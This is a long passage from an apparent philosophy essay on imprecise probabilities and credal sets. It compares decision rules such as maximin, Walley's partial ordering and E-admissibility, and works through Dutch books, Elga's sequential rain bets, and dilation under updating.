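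Bradley's test case is a bag of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest yellow or blue in an unknown mix. Suppose a cautious agent won't pay even $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if a marble drawn from the bag is yellow, or for the same ticket on blue. By Complementarity, it must be willing to take the other side and pay $0.90 for "not yellow" and $0.90 for "not blue". It will also pay $0.60 for "not red", which has a known 0.7 chance of winning. The three tickets cost $2.40, and exactly two of them pay out, so the agent loses $0.40 whichever colour is drawn.

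This apparent Dutch book against credal sets depends on Complementarity, which is the only reason the agent agreed to two of the purchases. Bradley argues that Complementarity is reasonable only when the agent declines to bet on yellow because the evidence points against it, which makes a bet on "not yellow" attractive. Complementarity also applies when the agent declines because there is little evidence either way, but then the agent has no more reason to pay $0.90 for "not yellow" than to pay $0.10 for "yellow".

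A critic could reply that an agent forced to take one side of every bet would have to obey the probability axioms or face a sure loss. Bradley agrees, but denies that we can infer the agent's beliefs from this. If people could bet only at quotients of 0 or 1, they would have to bet as if they were certain of everything, but nobody would infer that they were. I see no flaw in this as an argument about belief, but it shouldn't be taken as advice, because someone who can't abstain still needs a consistent set of two-way prices.

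### De Finetti's defence of the single price

De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage answered Smith in 1962. As Vicig and Seidenfeld report, they conceded that nobody accepts every bet the theory requires. They took the theory to describe an ideal agent who has thought everything through, so a gap between prices shows only that a real agent hasn't finished thinking. They compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. We can work out only limits for its area, but the triangle still has a definite area.

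The analogy is persuasive if the agent already has an exact credence and hasn't measured it yet. But with the bag of marbles, there seems to be nothing to measure, because further thought won't reveal how many marbles are yellow. *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* argues that de Finetti and Savage themselves sometimes allowed an interval of initial probabilities to bear on how an agent ought to reason.

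They also argued that the gap costs money. In their example, which Vicig and Seidenfeld give in euros, a seller offers 200 tickets. A hundred are priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and each pays €100 if some event happens. The other hundred have the same prices, and each pays €100 if the event doesn't happen. An agent with a credence of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets for the event and the 37 cheapest against it. De Finetti and Savage assumed that an agent with a credence from 0.53 to 0.73 would buy only the 53 cheapest for it and the 27 cheapest against it.

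| Tickets bought | Cost | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 for, 37 against | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| 53 for, 27 against | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |
| 53 for, 47 against | €2,559 | €2,741 | €2,141 |

The agent in the second row ends up €90 worse off than the one in the first, whatever happens. It turned down ten tickets for the event and ten against it, which together cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000.

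Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the agent in the second row uses the wrong decision rule. It compares each ticket with buying nothing, ignoring the other 199. That works for an agent with one probability function, because the expected value of a combination is the sum of its tickets' expected values. Worst-case expected values don't add up this way. An agent that applies the maximin rule to whole combinations buys the tickets in the third row. Its expected gain is at least €2,459 anywhere in its range of credences, compared with €2,359 for the first row. So the example counts against judging tickets separately, but not against having a gap between prices.

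### What Walley and the maximin rule each give up

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. The other holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. An agent that maximises expected value can't have these preferences, since black and red would both need a probability below one half in the second urn.

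Suppose an agent's credence in black from the second urn ranges from 0 to 1. A bet on either colour from that urn then has a worst-case expected value of $0, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn, so maximin favours the first urn whichever colour the agent bets on.

Walley's agent has no preference between the urns. Depending on which function in the credal set is used, the expected value of betting on black from the second urn is anywhere from $50 lower to $50 higher than that of betting on black from the first, so neither bet is better under every function. De Cooman and Hermans describe Bayesians as "completely decisive" and consider a model that allows indecision more realistic. Like Girón and Ríos, Walley gives up completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two options.

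Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness and weaken a different axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change the agent's preference between them. Maximin violates this. The agent is indifferent between bets on black and red from the second urn, because both are worth $0 in the worst case. Suppose each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. Red mixed with red is the same bet, worth $0. Black mixed with red means tossing a fair coin to pick the colour, which gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, and so is worth $50.

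The mixture helps because each bet pays well in the states where the other pays badly. A fixed payment can't offset a bet in this way, so Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option pays the same in every state. They also assume the aversion to uncertainty that leads Ingrid to prefer a coin toss, and standard axioms such as transitivity and continuity. They prove that an agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it ranks options by worst-case expected utility over some closed convex credal set.

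| How the agent ranks options | Can rank any two options | Obeys full independence |
|---|---|---|
| By expected value under one function | Yes | Yes |
| Only when every function in the set agrees (Walley) | No | Yes |
| By worst-case expected value (maximin) | Yes | No |

Walley's ranking obeys independence because mixing two options with the same third option shrinks the difference between their expected values but doesn't change its sign under any probability function.

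Halpern doubts that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms capture rationality any better than the ones Savage used to derive expected utility, but he thinks they undercut the claim that Savage's axioms define rationality. He seems right to conclude no more than that, because an axiom system shows what a rule commits an agent to, and somebody who finds full independence compelling will reject the weaker version.

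Suppose an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". An agent with Walley's preferences can make both choices if it uses maximin to settle what those preferences leave open, but it can't on de Finetti's view of the gap. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that if choosing red over blue settles that blue has a probability below 1/3, then yellow must have one above 1/3, so the agent should bet on "not blue" rather than "not red".

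### The maximin agent as a buyer and as an owner

A maximin agent's buying price for a single ticket is the ticket's worst-case expected value. These prices meet Walley's condition by the lower envelope theorem, so buying tickets at them cannot guarantee the agent a loss. The agent fails de Finetti's stricter test only because its buying and selling prices differ.

The agent can still take a sure loss if it treats its ranking of options as a list of acceptable swaps, even when that ranking satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Suppose it owns two tickets on the second urn, one that pays $100 on black and one that pays $100 on red. It ranks a certain $1 above either ticket, since each is worth $0 in the worst case. If it evaluates each ticket while ignoring the other, it sells both for $1 each and turns a certain $100 into $2.

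Walley's prices rule out both sales, because the lowest selling price of each ticket is $100. The maximin agent can also avoid them if it compares everything it would own after each choice. Keeping both tickets is worth $100, while selling one could leave the agent with only $1.

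## Does refusing bets give up sure gains?

De Finetti and Savage's cautious buyer missed a guaranteed €90 by judging 200 tickets one at a time, and could have avoided this by comparing whole combinations of tickets. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) makes such comparisons harder by offering two bets in turn, so that the agent never chooses directly between taking both and taking neither.

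Both bets are about rain tomorrow. The first, the dry bet, wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. After the agent accepts or refuses it, the bookie offers the rain bet, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The agent knows beforehand that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather between them, and values every dollar equally. If it takes both bets, it wins one, loses the other and gains $5 whatever the weather.

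Suppose the agent's credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Bets taken | Expected value if credence is 0.1 | Expected value if credence is 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bet only | +$12.50 | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Rain bet only | −$7.50 | +$10.00 | −$7.50 |
| Both | +$5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If an agent accepts a bet only when the bet's own worst-case expected value is positive, it refuses the dry bet, then the rain bet, and ends up with nothing.

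Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position takes at least one of the bets. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.7 in rain takes only the rain bet, giving up the certain $5 from taking both for an expected $7.50. But no Bayesian refuses both, because the dry bet is favourable at any credence in rain below 0.6 and the rain bet at any credence above 0.4. Elga therefore objects to ending up with nothing when taking both bets would have been better in every state, not to passing up certain money, which Bayesians sometimes do too. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent's credences are always exact numbers.

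### Elga's search for a rule

Elga challenges defenders of credal sets to find a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves the agent some freedom over a single bet. Permissive rules don't forbid refusing both. If some functions in the credal set favour a bet and others don't, these rules make the bet optional, so the agent may refuse the dry bet and then the rain bet. Levi accepted this result for his own rule. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two different decisions. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and replied that cowards may be rational. Elga admits that he has no further argument against people who take this view and can only ask them to imagine the case vividly.

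A stricter rule would have the agent bet as if its credence were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too thin to justify a price of exactly $45. The philosopher Sarah Moss found a worse problem, which Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. An agent that follows the rule may not bet like any Bayesian. For instance, if a ball must be red, green or blue and the agent's credence in each colour runs from 0 to 1, every midpoint is 0.5. The agent would pay $1.50 for three tickets, one for each colour, that together return $1.

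Other rules link the two choices. Under one, refusing the dry bet might narrow the agent's credence in rain to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts the rain bet. But under the same rule, putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would make someone confident of rain. Elga rejects the rule because it requires people to change their minds without new evidence.

The agent could instead keep its credences and, when it refuses the dry bet, plan to take the rain bet and later follow through. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of credences in rain. On one occasion she has already refused the dry bet when she considers the rain bet. On another, the bookie offers her only the rain bet. In both cases she would win $15 or lose $10 by accepting and get nothing by refusing. But the planning rule forbids her to refuse in the first case and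 allows it in the second. Elga argues that what is rational for her can't differ between the cases when her choices are alike in every respect she cares about. He also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences, the view that each refusal is rational by itself but the pair is not. On this view, Sally's refusal of the rain bet would count against her only if she had refused the dry bet earlier. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that people who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want, and that this can be a reason to keep to them. But by the time Sally considers the rain bet, she can no longer get the certain $5. If she made a mistake, it was refusing the dry bet when she knew the rain bet was coming.

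### Taking the first bet because the second is coming

Elga originally listed maximin among the rules that can allow an agent to refuse both bets. His errata withdraw this claim. He credits a long correspondence with Seidenfeld, and also Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, who defended maximin against his argument. The agent has to reason backwards from the second choice and, at each step, judge everything it would own:

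| After the first offer | Second choice | Worst case of total holdings |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the dry bet | Takes the rain bet | +$5.00 |
| It holds the dry bet | Refuses the rain bet | −$5.00 |
| It holds nothing | Takes the rain bet | −$7.50 |
| It holds nothing | Refuses the rain bet | $0 |

The agent will accept the rain bet if it already holds the dry bet, and refuse it otherwise. So when it considers the dry bet, it is in effect choosing between a certain $5 and nothing. It takes the dry bet, then the rain bet, and earns the $5.

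Elga concedes that maximin escapes his argument but notes that the rule has other consequences some people find odd. Seidenfeld first showed that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, and Yoaav Isaacs gives a very simple example in an unpublished note.

Maximin also passes the Sally test, because an agent that holds nothing refuses the rain bet whether or not it has turned down the dry bet. It does treat the rain bet differently once it holds the dry bet. One might object that the money at stake in the rain bet is the same. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, answers that the agent cares about worst-case expected values, and these have changed. The rain bet is risky alone but safe for someone whose dry bet covers the loss. Elga's principle about Sally may seem obvious because a Bayesian who values every dollar equally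 values a bet the same whatever else they own.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent takes at least one bet whatever its range of credences in rain, not only when the range is 0.1 to 0.8. Let *a* be the agent's lowest credence in rain. If *a* is above 0.4, the rain bet alone has a worst-case expected value of 25*a* − 10 dollars, which is positive, so an agent that had refused the dry bet would take the rain bet. If *a* is 0.4 or less, the worst-case expected value of refusing the dry bet is at most zero. Taking the dry bet has a worst-case expected value of at least $5, because the agent will then add the rain bet for a sure $5 unless the dry bet alone has a higher worst-case expected value. So the agent takes the dry bet.

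The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credences, expects its credence in rain to stay the same, trusts itself to choose rationally later, and will remember its first choice. Chandler points out that Elga didn't argue for a principle that holds without these conditions. Such a principle doesn't follow from the rule that an agent should never choose an option if another is better in every state, because the agent never faces a choice between taking both bets and taking neither.

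The agent can accept the dry bet without being certain that the rain bet is coming. If it gives the second offer a probability of *r*, regardless of the weather, taking the dry bet has a worst-case expected value of 5*r* − 5(1 − *r*) = 10*r* − 5 dollars, which is positive whenever *r* is above one half. But if the agent has no idea that a second bet is coming, it refuses each one as it arrives and misses the $5. It is hard to call the maximin agent irrational for not using information it didn't have, but a Bayesian would take at least one of the bets without any warning.

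The more permissive rules can give up a sure gain even when the agent knows both bets are coming. If all four combinations of taking and refusing the bets were on one menu, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance would each forbid refusing both. Chandler shows that all three can allow the agent to refuse both when the bets come in turn. Suppose the dry bet comes first, and the agent thinks it has an even chance of taking the rain bet whether or not it takes the dry one. At a credence of 0.8 in rain, refusing the dry bet is worth $5 on average and taking it is worth nothing, so the agent may refuse. It may then refuse the rain bet too, because at a credence of 0.1 in rain that bet loses $7.50 on average.

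### An agent that cannot predict itself

To reason backwards, the agent has to know how it will respond to the second offer. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences typically don't know this. You would gladly pay one cent for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day, and you would refuse to pay 99 cents. At 45 cents you might waver and decide on a whim, and a slight change in your mood or surroundings could have changed your decision. She compares this to guessing whether a jar you saw only briefly holds at least 150 sweets. Even someone who knew all your evidence and preferences would struggle to predict your answer.

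She thinks this instability is typical of people with imprecise credences, so a rule that removes it misdescribes them. She therefore asks for a rule that allows unstable betting but still explains why refusing both of Elga's bets is irrational. Maximin doesn't allow unstable betting, and permissive rules can't explain why refusing both bets is irrational. The planning and sequence rules may meet both requirements, but their defenders still have to answer the Sally case.

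Elga's own position has a similar difficulty. If people can have exact credences and still bet erratically, exact credences don't explain what is wrong with refusing both bets. If exact credences guarantee stable betting, almost everyone is irrational. Mahtani thinks Elga can't avoid this problem by appealing to an ideal standard of rationality, because refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense.

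Her argument is convincing about people who waver, but it doesn't show that maximin is a bad rule to follow. An agent that consistently follows it, with a credence in rain from 0.1 to 0.8, refuses the 45-cent ticket every time and can predict that it will. An agent also needs less foresight to satisfy Elga's premise than to secure the $5. Suppose an agent applies maximin to the first offer but expects to decide the second by a mental coin toss. The worst-case expected value is then zero if it takes the dry bet and −$3.75 if it refuses. The agent therefore takes the dry bet, so it ends up with at least one bet however the coin lands.

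### A harder sequence

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, accepts Elga's premise and his verdict on Sally, and looks for a rule that respects both while keeping the freedom of permissive rules. Under his rule, Forward Looking, the agent considers only present and future choices. A sequence of choices is admissible if it is best under at least one function in the credal set. Each step must begin an admissible sequence. The agent must also avoid a step that could lead to an inadmissible sequence if another step guarantees an admissible one.

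In Elga's case, taking only the dry bet is best at credences below 0.4, taking both is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only the rain bet is best above 0.6. Refusing both is never best. The agent knows that it will later regard the rain bet as optional, so if it refuses the dry bet now, it may end up refusing both. If it takes the dry bet, either later choice completes an admissible sequence. It therefore has to take the dry bet, although that bet would be optional on its own. Sud proves that the rule always leads to an admissible sequence when an agent faces a finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition.

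He then constructs a game that defeats this strategy. A contestant opens one of doors 1 to 3 and afterwards one of doors 4 to 6. The prizes depend on some proposition *q*, and the contestant's credence in *q* runs from 0 to 1. Door 4 adds $4 if *q* is true and costs $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 adds $2 either way. The table gives the total for each pair, first if *q* is true and then if it is false:

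| First door | With door 4 | With door 5 | With door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 ($9 or $5) | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 ($5 or $10) | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 ($8 or $7) | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

Door 4 is the best second choice if *q* is certainly true, door 5 if it is certainly false, and door 6 if the credence in *q* is one half, so a permissive rule allows all three. Each of the first three doors can therefore lead to a pair that pays less than another pair whether *q* is true or false. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. Forward Looking applies only to two-way choices, and Sud doubts that any natural extension of it would help here.

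E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all fail, since each can let the contestant open door 1 and then door 5. The planning and sequence rules avoid the bad pairs but still violate Elga's verdict on Sally. Maximin also avoids the bad pairs. Door 6 gives the best worst-case total after any first door, which is $7 after door 1 or 2 and $9 after door 3. The contestant therefore opens doors 3 and 6 and gets $9 or $10. The short-sighted version of maximin, which judges each stage alone and failed Elga's simpler test, picks the same doors because door 3 pays at least $7 and door 6 always pays $2. So the game is a problem for permissive rules but not for either version of maximin.

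Sud credits another difficult case to the philosopher Seamus Bradley, in which an agent can't say which of two bets is better. It must add a small bonus to one of them and then choose which to keep. A permissive rule lets it add the bonus to one bet and keep the other. An agent that follows maximin and looks ahead adds the bonus to the bet it will keep.

Sud is unwilling to rely on maximin, partly because most supporters of credal sets want a permissive rule. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, likewise complains that maximin is too precise, since it ranks every pair of options and so leaves no room for suspending judgement. But he also gives a counterexample to three alternatives, Forward Looking and rules by Moss and Susanna Rinard, which all forbid refusing both of Elga's bets. It uses Ellsberg's urn of red, blue and yellow marbles, but with two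 draws, and the first marble is put back before the second. The agent chooses between red and blue for the first draw, and between "not red" and "not blue" for the second. All three rules forbid a firm preference for the usual cautious pair, red and "not red", because no single probability function favours both choices. They forbid refusing both of Elga's bets for the same reason.

Bradley says that maximin requires the cautious choices in both draws, whether or not the agent looks ahead. That is right if the agent judges each bet alone, but if it judges its total holdings, it has another equally good plan. Suppose each bet pays $1 and the share of blue marbles is *b*. Betting on blue first and on "not blue" second is worth *b* + (1 − *b*) = $1 on average, whatever the mix. The cautious choices, red followed by "not red", are also worth exactly $1 on average. So maximin still allows the cautious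 choices, which is all Bradley asks of a rule, but an agent that looks ahead can equally well choose the two uncertain bets, because they offset each other.

### Is a missed gain as bad as a sure loss?

An agent that passes up a sure gain of $5 ends up $5 short of what it could have had, as does an agent that accepts a sure loss of $5. But a bookie can repeat the sure loss until the agent has no money left, while an agent that refuses Elga's bets a thousand times still has the money it started with.

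According to the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, whose argument Sud reports, a Dutch book shows that a Bayesian's credences commit it to regarding as fair a package of bets that clearly isn't. By contrast, an agent with a credal set may refuse a bet because it has no view about whether the bet is fair, in which case its two refusals don't express conflicting judgements. Maximin does rank refusing both bets above taking either one alone, and taking both above refusing both, but this is consistent if each bet covers the other's loss. The agent that refuses both is mistaken because it decides about the first bet as though no second bet were coming, when it knows that one is.

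Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what makes a sequence of choices rational. As Bradley later describes their view, a theory must not require an agent to accept a sure loss, but it needn't forbid every series of choices that leads to one. E-admissibility would meet this standard, because it allows but doesn't require an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets.

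The excuse is weaker if the bookie charges $1 for the chance to take the bets. Paying the fee and taking both bets leaves the agent with $4 whatever the weather, so a permissive rule can allow it to pay. But the rule can then allow the agent to refuse each bet and lose $1 for certain. A maximin agent that looks ahead would pay the dollar and collect the $5. An agent that judges each bet separately but knows it will refuse both would not pay. So the missed gain becomes a sure loss only for an agent that doesn't know what it will do next.

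### What refusing Omega gives up

Elga's complaint would apply to Ingrid if she could bet both yes and no on Omega's question, because the two bets together would earn her ten cents for certain. If she knew beforehand that Omega would offer her the two bets in turn, she would take both, just as the maximin agent takes both of Elga's bets.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the bettor, Ingrid, can take only one side of a bet. None of her options pays in every state, so she doesn't give up a sure gain by refusing. Levi objected that every function in her credal set favours one side or the other. But Elga's case against refusing both bets rests on the certain $5 that the agent could have had, not on that kind of agreement, and Omega offers Ingrid no certain gain. She would have one if she knew that Omega was going to ask the same question twice before revealing the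 answer. She could then bet yes the first time and no the second, and make ten cents.

If Omega chooses questions blindly, Ingrid gives up an average of five cents a round by refusing to bet, but that gain is expected, not certain.

Omega could also use Elga's bets against some Bayesians. If a Bayesian has a credence of 0.7 in each of several propositions and Omega knows that one of them is false, Omega can offer the two bets on that proposition. The Bayesian takes only the bet that wins if the proposition is true, and loses $10. A maximin agent whose credence in each proposition runs from 0.1 to 0.8 takes both bets and gains $5, whichever proposition Omega picks.

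## Can a quasi-Bayesian be exploited when it updates?

Elga's two bets came one after the other, but the agent learned nothing about the weather in between. If an agent does learn something between two bets, its credences change, and a bookie may be able to profit from the change. A Bayesian can prevent this by conditioning. A quasi-Bayesian that conditions every function in its credal set and then follows the maximin rule can still suffer a sure loss, even if the bookie knows nothing that the agent doesn't.

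### The book against agents that don't condition

The standard argument for conditioning is a Dutch book with bets at two different times. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight, and a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow if it does. Conditioning would give the agent a credence of 0.8 in rain once it sees the barometer fall. Instead, it plans to adopt a credence of 0.6. Following the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bookie sells the agent three bets before the barometer moves:

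- for $0.40, a bet that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains
- for $0.40, a bet that pays $0.80 if the barometer doesn't fall
- for $0.10, a bet that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls

Each price is fair by the agent's own credences. Together, the two $0.40 bets amount to a rain ticket for $0.80, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall. If it does fall, the agent considers $0.60 a fair price for the ticket, and the bookie buys it back at that price.

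| | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket with refund, bought at $0.80 | −$0.80 | $0 |
| Rain ticket sold back | +$0.60 | No sale |
| Side bet on the barometer, bought at $0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the agent planned to adopt a credence above 0.8, the bookie would reverse all the trades.

The bookie must know the agent's plan in advance to size the side bet. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument therefore counts only against planning to depart from conditioning. An agent that makes no plan and finds itself with a credence of 0.6 the next morning is not exposed to this Dutch book.

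The possible pieces of news must also exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow showed that otherwise even an agent that conditions can face a Dutch book. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and a friend will say either "it isn't in box 1" or "it isn't in box 3". If the coin is in box 2, the friend could say either. An agent that conditions only on the content of the remark raises its credence in box 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever remark it hears. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on box 2 from the agent for $0.34 beforehand and sell it back for $0.49 afterwards. The agent can avoid this loss by conditioning on the fact that the friend chose to make that remark.

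Skyrms proved that conditioning protects an agent from a Dutch book when the possible pieces of news exclude one another. The reasoning behind the converse theorem also applies here, because each bet has an expected value of zero or more under the agent's original probability function, whether the agent takes it before or after the news.

### News that widens the range

When an agent learns something, its credal set can change in a way that no single credence function can. Suppose someone has tossed two coins and covered them. The first coin is fair. The second may have any bias, so the agent's credence that it landed heads ranges from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent under every function in the credal set. A helper looks at both coins and reports only whether they match.

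Take one function from the set, and let *b* be its probability that the second coin landed heads. The coins match if both landed heads, which has probability 0.5*b*, or if both landed tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − *b*). So the probability of a match is 0.5 for every *b*, and

*p*(first coin heads | match) = 0.5*b* / 0.5 = *b*

*p*(first coin heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − *b*) / 0.5 = 1 − *b*

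Before the report, the agent's credence that the first coin landed heads was exactly 0.5. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, whichever report the helper gives. This effect, in which conditioning makes a credence less precise whatever the agent learns, is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) study it in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*.

The philosopher Roger White finds this hard to accept, because a report about a match with a coin of unknown bias seems irrelevant to the fair coin. But it is irrelevant only if *b* is exactly 0.5. If the second coin lands heads nine times in ten, a match is good evidence that the fair coin landed heads too, and if it lands heads one time in ten, a match is good evidence that the fair coin landed tails. The agent knows that the report is probably evidence about the fair coin, but not whether it favors heads or tails.

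White also objects that if the agent knows its credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever it hears, it seems that it should adopt that range now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two reports lead to different credal sets, even though both sets give heads the same range. The function with *b* = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match and 0.1 otherwise, which average to 0.5. No function gives heads a low probability after both reports.

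Ingrid's refusal of Omega's bet also depended on dilation, since hearing the question was what widened her credence in yes.

### A sure loss from dilation

Before the helper reports, a bookie offers the agent a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if the first coin landed heads. The ticket has an expected value of $0.50 under every function in the credal set, so buying it has a worst-case expected value of +$0.10, and a maximin agent buys it. After the report, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for $0.05. Keeping it now has a worst-case expected value of zero, while selling it brings in $0.05 for certain, so the agent sells. The agent has then lost $0.35 however the coins landed.

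The bookie can exploit the quasi-Bayesian agent without seeing the coins or knowing anything else that the agent doesn't. This Dutch book therefore meets the equal-information condition, which Omega's scheme violated.

Ingrid can also be exploited if she considers each decision only when it arises. On Monday she buys a $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if the answer to A is yes. On Tuesday Omega asks one of its two questions. Whichever question it asks, her credal set includes a probability function under which that choice makes it certain that the answer to A is no, so she sells the ticket for $0.05. Bob, who has a single probability function, would value the ticket at $0.50 on both days and keep it.

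An example from Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, can produce an even larger loss. Here is a version with a signal that is either green or red, and a credal set that consists of two functions and their mixtures:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a green signal | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the ticket wins, given green | 0.99 | 0.01 |
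| Probability that the ticket wins, given red | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Probability that the ticket wins, before the signal | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A maximin agent would pay $0.90 for this $1 ticket. After either signal, its expected value under the worst function is one cent, so the agent would sell it for $0.05 and lose $0.85. If the signal is green, the worst function is the one that had assigned green a probability of 1 per cent. Conditioning each function separately ignores how well it predicted the signal.

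### Foresight, plans and swaps

An agent that knows about the buy-back offer in advance can avoid the $0.35 loss in several ways. The table shows how different agents do with the ticket on the fair coin:

| How the agent decides | Buys at $0.40 | Sells at $0.05 | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer as it comes | Yes | Yes | −$0.35 | −$0.35 |
| Foresees that it would sell | No | | $0 | $0 |
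| Makes a plan and keeps to it | Yes | No | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Trades only if the trade's own worst case is positive | Yes | No | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |

Reasoning backwards earned the maximin agent a certain $5 in Elga's case, but it works less well here. The agent foresees that if it bought the ticket, it would sell it after either report and lose $0.35, so it declines to buy. It avoids the sure loss but gives up a purchase that every function in its credal set values at +$0.10.

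The planner compares complete policies before the report. If it buys the ticket, keeping it whatever the report is worth $0.50 under every function, and selling it whatever the report is worth $0.05. Selling after one possible report and keeping after the other has a worst-case expected value of $0.025, because some function makes the ticket worthless when the agent keeps it. So the best plan is to buy the ticket and keep it. But once the helper has reported, the conditioned credal set favours selling, and the planner needs a reason to ignore this. Elga's objection to a bare rule against breaking plans applies here too.

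The last agent in the table checks whether the swap itself is favourable. Selling would give it five cents for a ticket that could be worth up to a dollar, so the swap has a worst-case expected value of −$0.95, and the agent keeps the ticket without needing a plan. This policy is safe in general, for much the same reason that conditioning protects a Bayesian. Under any one function in the original credal set, every trade the agent makes, before or after the news, has an expected value of zero or more, so the trades can't add up to a sure loss.

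The drawback is inertia, meaning that this agent keeps whichever it already holds, the ticket or the cash. If it heard the report while holding cash, it would refuse to buy the same ticket for $0.05, since the purchase has a worst-case expected value of −$0.05. This fits Walley's view that the agent has no preference between the ticket and the cash, but the agent loses the complete ranking of options that the maximin rule provides.

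### Paying to avoid free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by receiving free information before a decision. For each possible piece of news *N* and option *f*,

Σ *p*(*N*) × max *E*ₚ(*f* | *N*) ≥ max *E*ₚ(*f*)

The sum runs over the possible pieces of news, and each maximum is over the options. The left-hand side is what the agent expects to get if it chooses after hearing the news, and the right-hand side is what it expects if it chooses before. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the news and pick the same option.

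Suppose a Bayesian owns the ticket on the fair coin, knows that the second coin lands heads nine times in ten, and can sell the ticket for $0.45. Without the report, the Bayesian keeps the ticket, which is worth $0.50. With the report, the Bayesian keeps the ticket after a match, when the ticket is worth $0.90, and sells it otherwise. The average value is then 0.5 × $0.90 + 0.5 × $0.45 = $0.675, so the Bayesian would pay up to $0.175 for the report.

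Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that dilation conflicts with this result. If the second coin's bias is unknown, a maximin agent that hears the report sells for $0.45 either way, so the report costs it $0.05. If the bookie offers only $0.05, the report costs it $0.45. An agent that owns the ticket and foresees this would pay the helper $0.30 to stay silent, and would end up $0.30 poorer in every state than if it had listened and kept the ticket. Bob had a similar problem when he paid to cancel a bet he could have refused.

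The maximin agent would have no reason to pay to avoid the report if it could commit to a plan beforehand. The plans available with the report include every plan available without it, so the best worst-case expected value can't fall. The agent pays because of how it expects to respond to the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele think part of Good's result survives for credal sets, but that the puzzle remains.

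### When does the adversary choose?

A maximin agent chooses as if an adversary will pick the worst probability function in its credal set. Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict between the agent's plan and its later choice by when the adversary picks. In one game, a bookie chooses a function before the news arrives and must keep it. The agent's best strategy is then the maximin plan, and the agent has no reason to change its mind later. In the other game, the bookie chooses after seeing the news, so the agent should condition every function on the news and then apply maximin.

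In their example, an agent must predict whether some quantity is 0 or 1, and knows only that the probability of 1 is 2/3. Before predicting, it observes a second quantity, but doesn't know how the two are related. The best plan is to predict 1 whatever it observes, which is wrong one time in three. But after either observation, the probability of 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the maximin agent chooses its prediction by tossing a fair coin, and is wrong half the time. This is sensible in the second game, because the observation also helps the bookie, and may help the bookie more than the agent.

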